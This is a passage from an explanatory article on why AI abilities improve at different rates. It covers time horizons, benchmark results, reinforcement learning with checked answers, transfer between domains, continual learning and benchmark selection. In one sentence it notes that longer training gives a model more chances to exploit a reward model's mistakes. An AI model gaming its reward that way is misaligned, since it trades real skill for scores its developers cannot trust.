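| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | 24% success on tasks under 45 minutes (GPT-5.5) |

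If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it is

h = h₀ × 2^(t ÷ T).

The starting length h₀ and the doubling time T are separate quantities, so one domain can be far behind another while improving just as fast. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. If both horizons doubled every four months, computer use would trail software by a constant delay of about two years. The gap in hours would still grow. For example, horizons of one minute and one hour are 59 minutes apart, and after three doublings they are nearly eight hours apart.

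Doubling times depend less than time horizons on whose solving times are used as the human baseline. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, using the five fastest human solvers of each puzzle as its baseline. Horizons at 50% success ranged from a few minutes for the weakest models to around three hours among the strongest. If ordinary solvers take four times as long on every puzzle, using their times instead would make every horizon four times as long but leave the doubling time unchanged.

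The doubling time does change if the slower solvers fall further behind on harder puzzles. If their times grow as the fastest solvers' times raised to the power m, the horizons are raised to the same power and the doubling time is divided by m. With m at 1.2, a doubling time of five months becomes about four. The Project Euler trend also rests on only seven points, too few to establish whether AI is now improving faster or slower at mathematics than at software.

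AI models have clearly become better at using computers, but their current rate of improvement is hard to determine. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI*, the best systems in 2025 scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a set of short computer tasks on which people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds. By the end of that year, models had come close to the human score. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 much longer tasks, and a task counts as complete only if the model meets every requirement.

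| Estimated human time | Tasks | Completed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 never reached 50% success, so its horizon must be below the range these results cover. Its success fell by only two tasks between the first and third rows, so length was a poor guide to which of the shorter tasks it could do. Extrapolating a precise horizon from these results, and then a doubling time, would be guesswork.

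The time people take is an even less suitable measure for knowledge. A chemist may know a melting point immediately or be unable to work it out in an hour, and a longer question doesn't necessarily require rarer knowledge. METR also excludes long jobs that people could split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and searching ten million words for one sentence doesn't count as a long task. This rule is reasonable for measuring sustained work, but it leaves out recall from long texts, where models most easily outperform people.

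Even within software and AI research, the choice of tasks can change the horizon as much as switching domains does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data on work inside AI companies and found 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on capability scores and METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long. Some of that difference comes from who was timed. METR's figures resemble the time a new employee or contractor would need, and Naam says a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, and real work is often less clearly defined than a benchmark task.

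Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predicted. A few months of data from one company are too little to establish a long-term rate. But if the difference persists, doubling times measured on tidy tasks will overstate how quickly models are improving at ordinary work, even in the domain where their progress has been tracked longest.

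## Explanations of uneven improvement

The main explanations of why AI abilities improve at different rates concern training data, how easily answers can be checked, the design of the models, the priorities of the companies that build them, and the tests used to measure progress. Training experiments can test some of these explanations directly, but the evidence for others is mostly patterns that fit several explanations.

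### What people write down

Language models learn mostly from text and pictures that people have produced, so abilities with many written examples should improve first. That fits the early lead in reading and general knowledge, but it fits the timing of progress in mathematics less well. The amount of mathematical writing did not change much between 2023, when models still seemed weak at word problems, and 2026, when they were proving open conjectures.

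*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues more specifically that the data lack information about mental functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. A published proof, for example, doesn't record how its author noticed that an earlier attempt was failing. The paper names these functions after dark matter, which astronomers can't see but infer from its gravity. Its list includes metacognition, cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, and social and common-sense reasoning. If the paper is right, these abilities should lag however much ordinary text developers add.

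The main example is a small programming task in which three leading models of late 2025 had to build a web page for practising three chess positions, each with a checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but the positions they put on it were often illegal. In interactive sessions, Claude Code kept repeating the failed approach instead of using a chess library to check the positions.

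Mineault and colleagues also compare how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. Someone who catches and repairs mistakes should do better than that on long tasks. Their curve can be written as

chance of success = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the length of the task and h is the length at which success is 50%. A k of 1 means a constant risk of failure per minute, and a lower k means the risk falls as the task goes on. They estimate k at 0.68 for recent models and 0.36 for people. On a task ten times as long as h, success would be 0.1% at a constant risk, 4% for the models and 20% for people.

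This is weak evidence about metacognition, though. The human estimate is based on two data points, and a mix of experts and novices would produce the same flat curve even if nobody corrected any mistakes, because those who succeed at long tasks would mostly be experts.

The count of benchmarks is more persuasive. Mineault and colleagues collected all 37 benchmarks from the launch documents of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and had GPT-5.2 sort them by the least-developed ability each one tests. The three tiers were abilities AI has largely mastered, such as understanding language; abilities with partial progress, such as planning; and rarely explored abilities, such as cognitive flexibility and understanding other minds. Nearly all the benchmarks fell in the middle tier. The only clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which they class as a test of flexibility, and τ²-bench, in which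 a model helps simulated customers. The researchers repeated the sorting 50 times, which checks that the labels are consistent but not that they are right.

Within about a year, OpenAI's models went from solving fewer than a fifth of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles to solving nearly all of them. This fits the idea that abilities improve once somebody measures them, but it suggests that at least this kind of flexibility did not need the remedy Mineault and colleagues propose. They would train models on data about how people think, including eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain recordings. They consider it an open question whether this would work, and suggest collecting about 500 hours of data before deciding whether to expand.

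### Answers a computer can check

Unlike most other work, mathematics and programming produce results that a computer can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a program marks the final answer right or wrong, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If this method drives recent progress, models should improve most on tasks with checkable answers.

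In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model in mathematics improves its other abilities. They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, one by reinforcement learning and the other by teaching it to copy a larger model's worked solutions to the same kind of problem.

| Test | Before | Reinforcement | Copying solutions |
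|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

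Reinforcement learning improved every score, including those in domains outside the training, while training the model to copy solutions sharply lowered some of them. The very large gain in planning and the gain on CoQA probably overstate how much mathematical training helps in other domains. Before training, the model scored near 10% on both, perhaps because it had not yet learned to answer in the expected form. Without those two tests, the average gain was 26 points in mathematics, about 10 in other kinds of reasoning and about 4 on tasks that need little reasoning.

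The results are less favourable for a model that has already learned how to answer questions. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started with a small model that had already learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. Training it on 40,000 mathematics problems raised its mathematics scores by 3.1 points but lowered its average score in other areas by 1.8. It improved at programming but got worse at questions that depend on specialist knowledge, such as medicine and law. They also compared 18 published models with their predecessors. Those trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 on the specialist knowledge questions.

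Gains in mathematics do not reliably carry over even to programming. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematical training helped with puzzles but often reduced programming scores. Similarly, *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on textbook proofs raised scores for reasoning with specialist knowledge by 4.5 points but made models worse at following prescribed procedures.

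Training a model on questions with checkable answers does not always make it better at that kind of question. Hu and colleagues trained their model on 40,000 questions from outside mathematics and programming, and it improved at mathematics but got worse at the kind of knowledge questions it was trained on. They suggest that legal, medical and financial problems have too little method in common for practice on some to help with others.

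Checkable answers are not always necessary either. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. One copy worked on mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another answered ordinary chat requests, and a reward model, a separate model trained to predict human preferences, scored its replies.

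| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The chat-trained model was given no correct answers in training, yet it nearly matched the other model on mathematics and programming and was far better at conversation. This seriously weakens the simple claim that mathematics leads because its answers are checkable. But each run took only about three hours on one machine, and most of the gain in mathematics came within the first 1,000 prompts. Developers train their leading models for much longer, which gives a model more chances to exploit a reward model's mistakes, and a program that compares an answer with the correct one is harder to exploit. Training with checked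 answers also had its clearest advantage on AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, though the difference was small.

Many facts can be checked too, so if the explanation is right, the same training should improve recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that it does. The study rewarded models for correct short answers, with no written reasoning, and removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training set. Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, but its score on SimpleQA did not improve from 5.4%.

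Yang and colleagues took questions the models had first got wrong and sampled 128 answers to each from the model as it was before the training. Training fixed about 52% of the questions for which 9 to 16 samples were correct, but only 6% to 13% of those for which none were. So the training mostly made models more reliable at producing facts they already had. Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly each time, its chance of doing so at least once in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

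Researchers dispute whether this is also true of reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes a 2025 study of two mathematics tests. When the untrained model had up to 1,024 attempts, at most 1% of the problems were solvable only by the trained model. Yin and colleagues found that their trained models kept an advantage, but they allowed only 32 attempts. If the training mainly makes existing ability reliable, it will help most in subjects that the original text already covered well, such as mathematics.

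### Weights that stop changing

A language model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, normally stay fixed after training, which would explain the lack of progress in long-term memory storage. If this explanation is right, a model whose weights can change should learn from experience in ways that a model that relies on notes cannot.

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, tested that prediction with coloured-grid puzzles from the ARC series. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, met 25 puzzle rules eight times each, always with a new grid. It paid one unit for every example it requested and every wrong answer, up to a budget of 16 per puzzle, and failing cost the whole budget. Afterwards the researchers stopped all learning and tested it on new grids for the same rules and on 100 unfamiliar puzzles. They measured the benefit of experience as

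share saved = (cost with memory wiped − cost with memory) ÷ cost with memory wiped.

| What the model kept | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on unfamiliar puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Examples it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

Stored programs worked at least as well as new weights for familiar rules, but only changing the weights clearly helped with unfamiliar ones. The model learned its new weights by imitating a larger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, so the larger model's teaching could also explain the gain. To control for this, Lenton and colleagues also had the larger model write notes for the smaller one, but the notes gave almost no benefit on unfamiliar puzzles.

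Some of the 29% came from learning to use the software. Before training, the model solved 18 of the unfamiliar puzzles inside the software and 31 with a simpler set-up. Afterwards it solved 47 to 52, so it had also become better at the puzzles themselves. Attempts to train it without a teacher model failed, which matters because the best models have no stronger model to imitate.

The same experiments show that a model with fixed weights can still have useful memory. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, showed no measurable savings with three standard note-keeping systems because it had trouble deciding what to keep. When the researchers told it to write, test and store a program for each rule, it showed savings of 62% to 72% on familiar rules.

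Other tests from 2026 compare ways of keeping information without changing the weights. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave models a series of related problems, such as questions about a database with confusing table names, and measured how much of the possible improvement they gained from experience. For example, a model that scored 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it would have gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context window, gained 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. Some systems repeated early mistakes despite feedback, so keeping information was only part of the difficulty. The benchmark did not test any system that updates its weights.

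The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests AI systems on 120 professional tasks. Each task has five levels, and a system must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. These scores alone are little evidence of whether it learned, because a system that neither learned nor forgot anything, with a steady 75% chance of passing each level, would pass about 45% of the levels and finish about 24% of the tasks.

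Researchers have known since 1989 that updating a neural network's weights to learn something new can overwrite what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark where external memory outperformed weight updates and forgetting got worse as interactions grew longer. It also points out that people can inspect stored notes and undo changes to them. Developers therefore have good reasons to keep the weights fixed, and the weakness in storage is partly a result of that choice, not purely a limit of the architecture.

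### What developers pay for

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds to examine how much it matters which abilities companies choose to work on. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and abilities improve together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers invest in each one.

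AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised programs on many language tasks at once.

Benchmark scores would look much the same under the deep and contingent explanations. Epoch AI sees some evidence for the contingent explanation in its "Claudiness" component, because Anthropic's work on long computer tasks didn't carry over to advanced mathematics. It also cites developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability improved performance on everything. But companies might buy such tasks even under the deep explanation, if practice in one industry also helped in others.

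Epoch AI suggests telling the worlds apart by testing an unusual ability that no developer has trained for, using fresh questions. If scores rose along with general capability, that would support the deep world. If they stayed flat while everything else improved, the contingent world would look more likely. But outsiders don't know what the models have seen in training, so they can't be sure which abilities are unusual.

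Training experiments avoid that problem because the researchers choose the data. A useful measure is

transfer = average gain in untrained domains ÷ average gain in the trained domain.

Transfer near 1 would favour the deep world and transfer near 0 the contingent one, as long as the tests are comparable enough to average. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, transfer from mathematics was about 0.4 to other reasoning and 0.15 to tasks that need little reasoning, excluding the two tests with very low starting scores. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, transfer to specialist knowledge was negative. Abilities seem to rise together when they share methods, while distant ones mostly have to be trained separately. However, these experiments tested only the last stage of training, on small models. The strongest case for the deep world comes from the earlier stage, when a model learns to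 predict enormous amounts of text.

The difference matters for forecasts. If broad progress depends on developers working on every ability, it can continue only while they can afford to do so.

### Which tests people build

Some of the unevenness may come from the tests. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention than others. Suppose models are equally good at two abilities, and scores on possible tests of each average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points. If researchers publish one typical test of the first ability and the hardest of ten tests of the second, the expected scores are 60% and about 37%, so a chart would show a gap of about 23 points even though the models are equally good at both.

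Launch documents may have the opposite bias. If Mineault and colleagues' count is right, developers mostly report tests of abilities in which models have already improved, which makes models' abilities look more even than they are. We can't tell from the published scores which bias is larger.

A test designed before anyone knew how models would do on it avoids the first bias. The Wechsler scale is such a test, since psychologists built it for people, and the 2024 models' verbal and perceptual scores on it were still very far apart. Selective testing can therefore exaggerate unevenness but can't explain all of it.

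Tests can also cause uneven progress, because a popular benchmark gives developers a target. An ability without a popular benchmark may lag even if it would be easy to improve.

### Which explanations compete

Most of these explanations can be true together. A model first learns a subject from written text, becomes reliable at it through training on answers that can be checked, and gets more training in the subjects its developers choose. Mathematics has a huge written record, answers that are easy to check, and companies eager to win olympiad medals, so its rapid progress can't show which of the three mattered most.

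Abilities with only some of these advantages are more informative. A program can check answers in clock reading, and a computer can draw as many practice clocks as needed. Yet a year after ClockBench appeared, the best model still misread a third of the clocks, so checkable answers weren't enough. Given Gemini's progress on image algebra, low priority or weak perception is a likelier cause than a fixed architectural limit. Lack of interest is a poor explanation for slow progress on long-term memory, because a model that remembered its work would be very valuable to the companies selling it. A better explanation is the difficulty of changing a model's weights without damaging them.

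The explanations disagree on narrower points. The deep and contingent worlds are incompatible in their pure forms, but the truth can lie between them. Mineault and colleagues' remedy competes with the view that ordinary training will be enough once someone builds a good test, and the jump in ARC-AGI-2 scores supports this view for at least one ability on their list. For memory, the dispute is whether better notes are enough or the weights have to change. The evidence so far favours notes for repeating a known task and changed weights for getting better at new ones, but the clearest comparison comes from one small model solving grid puzzles.
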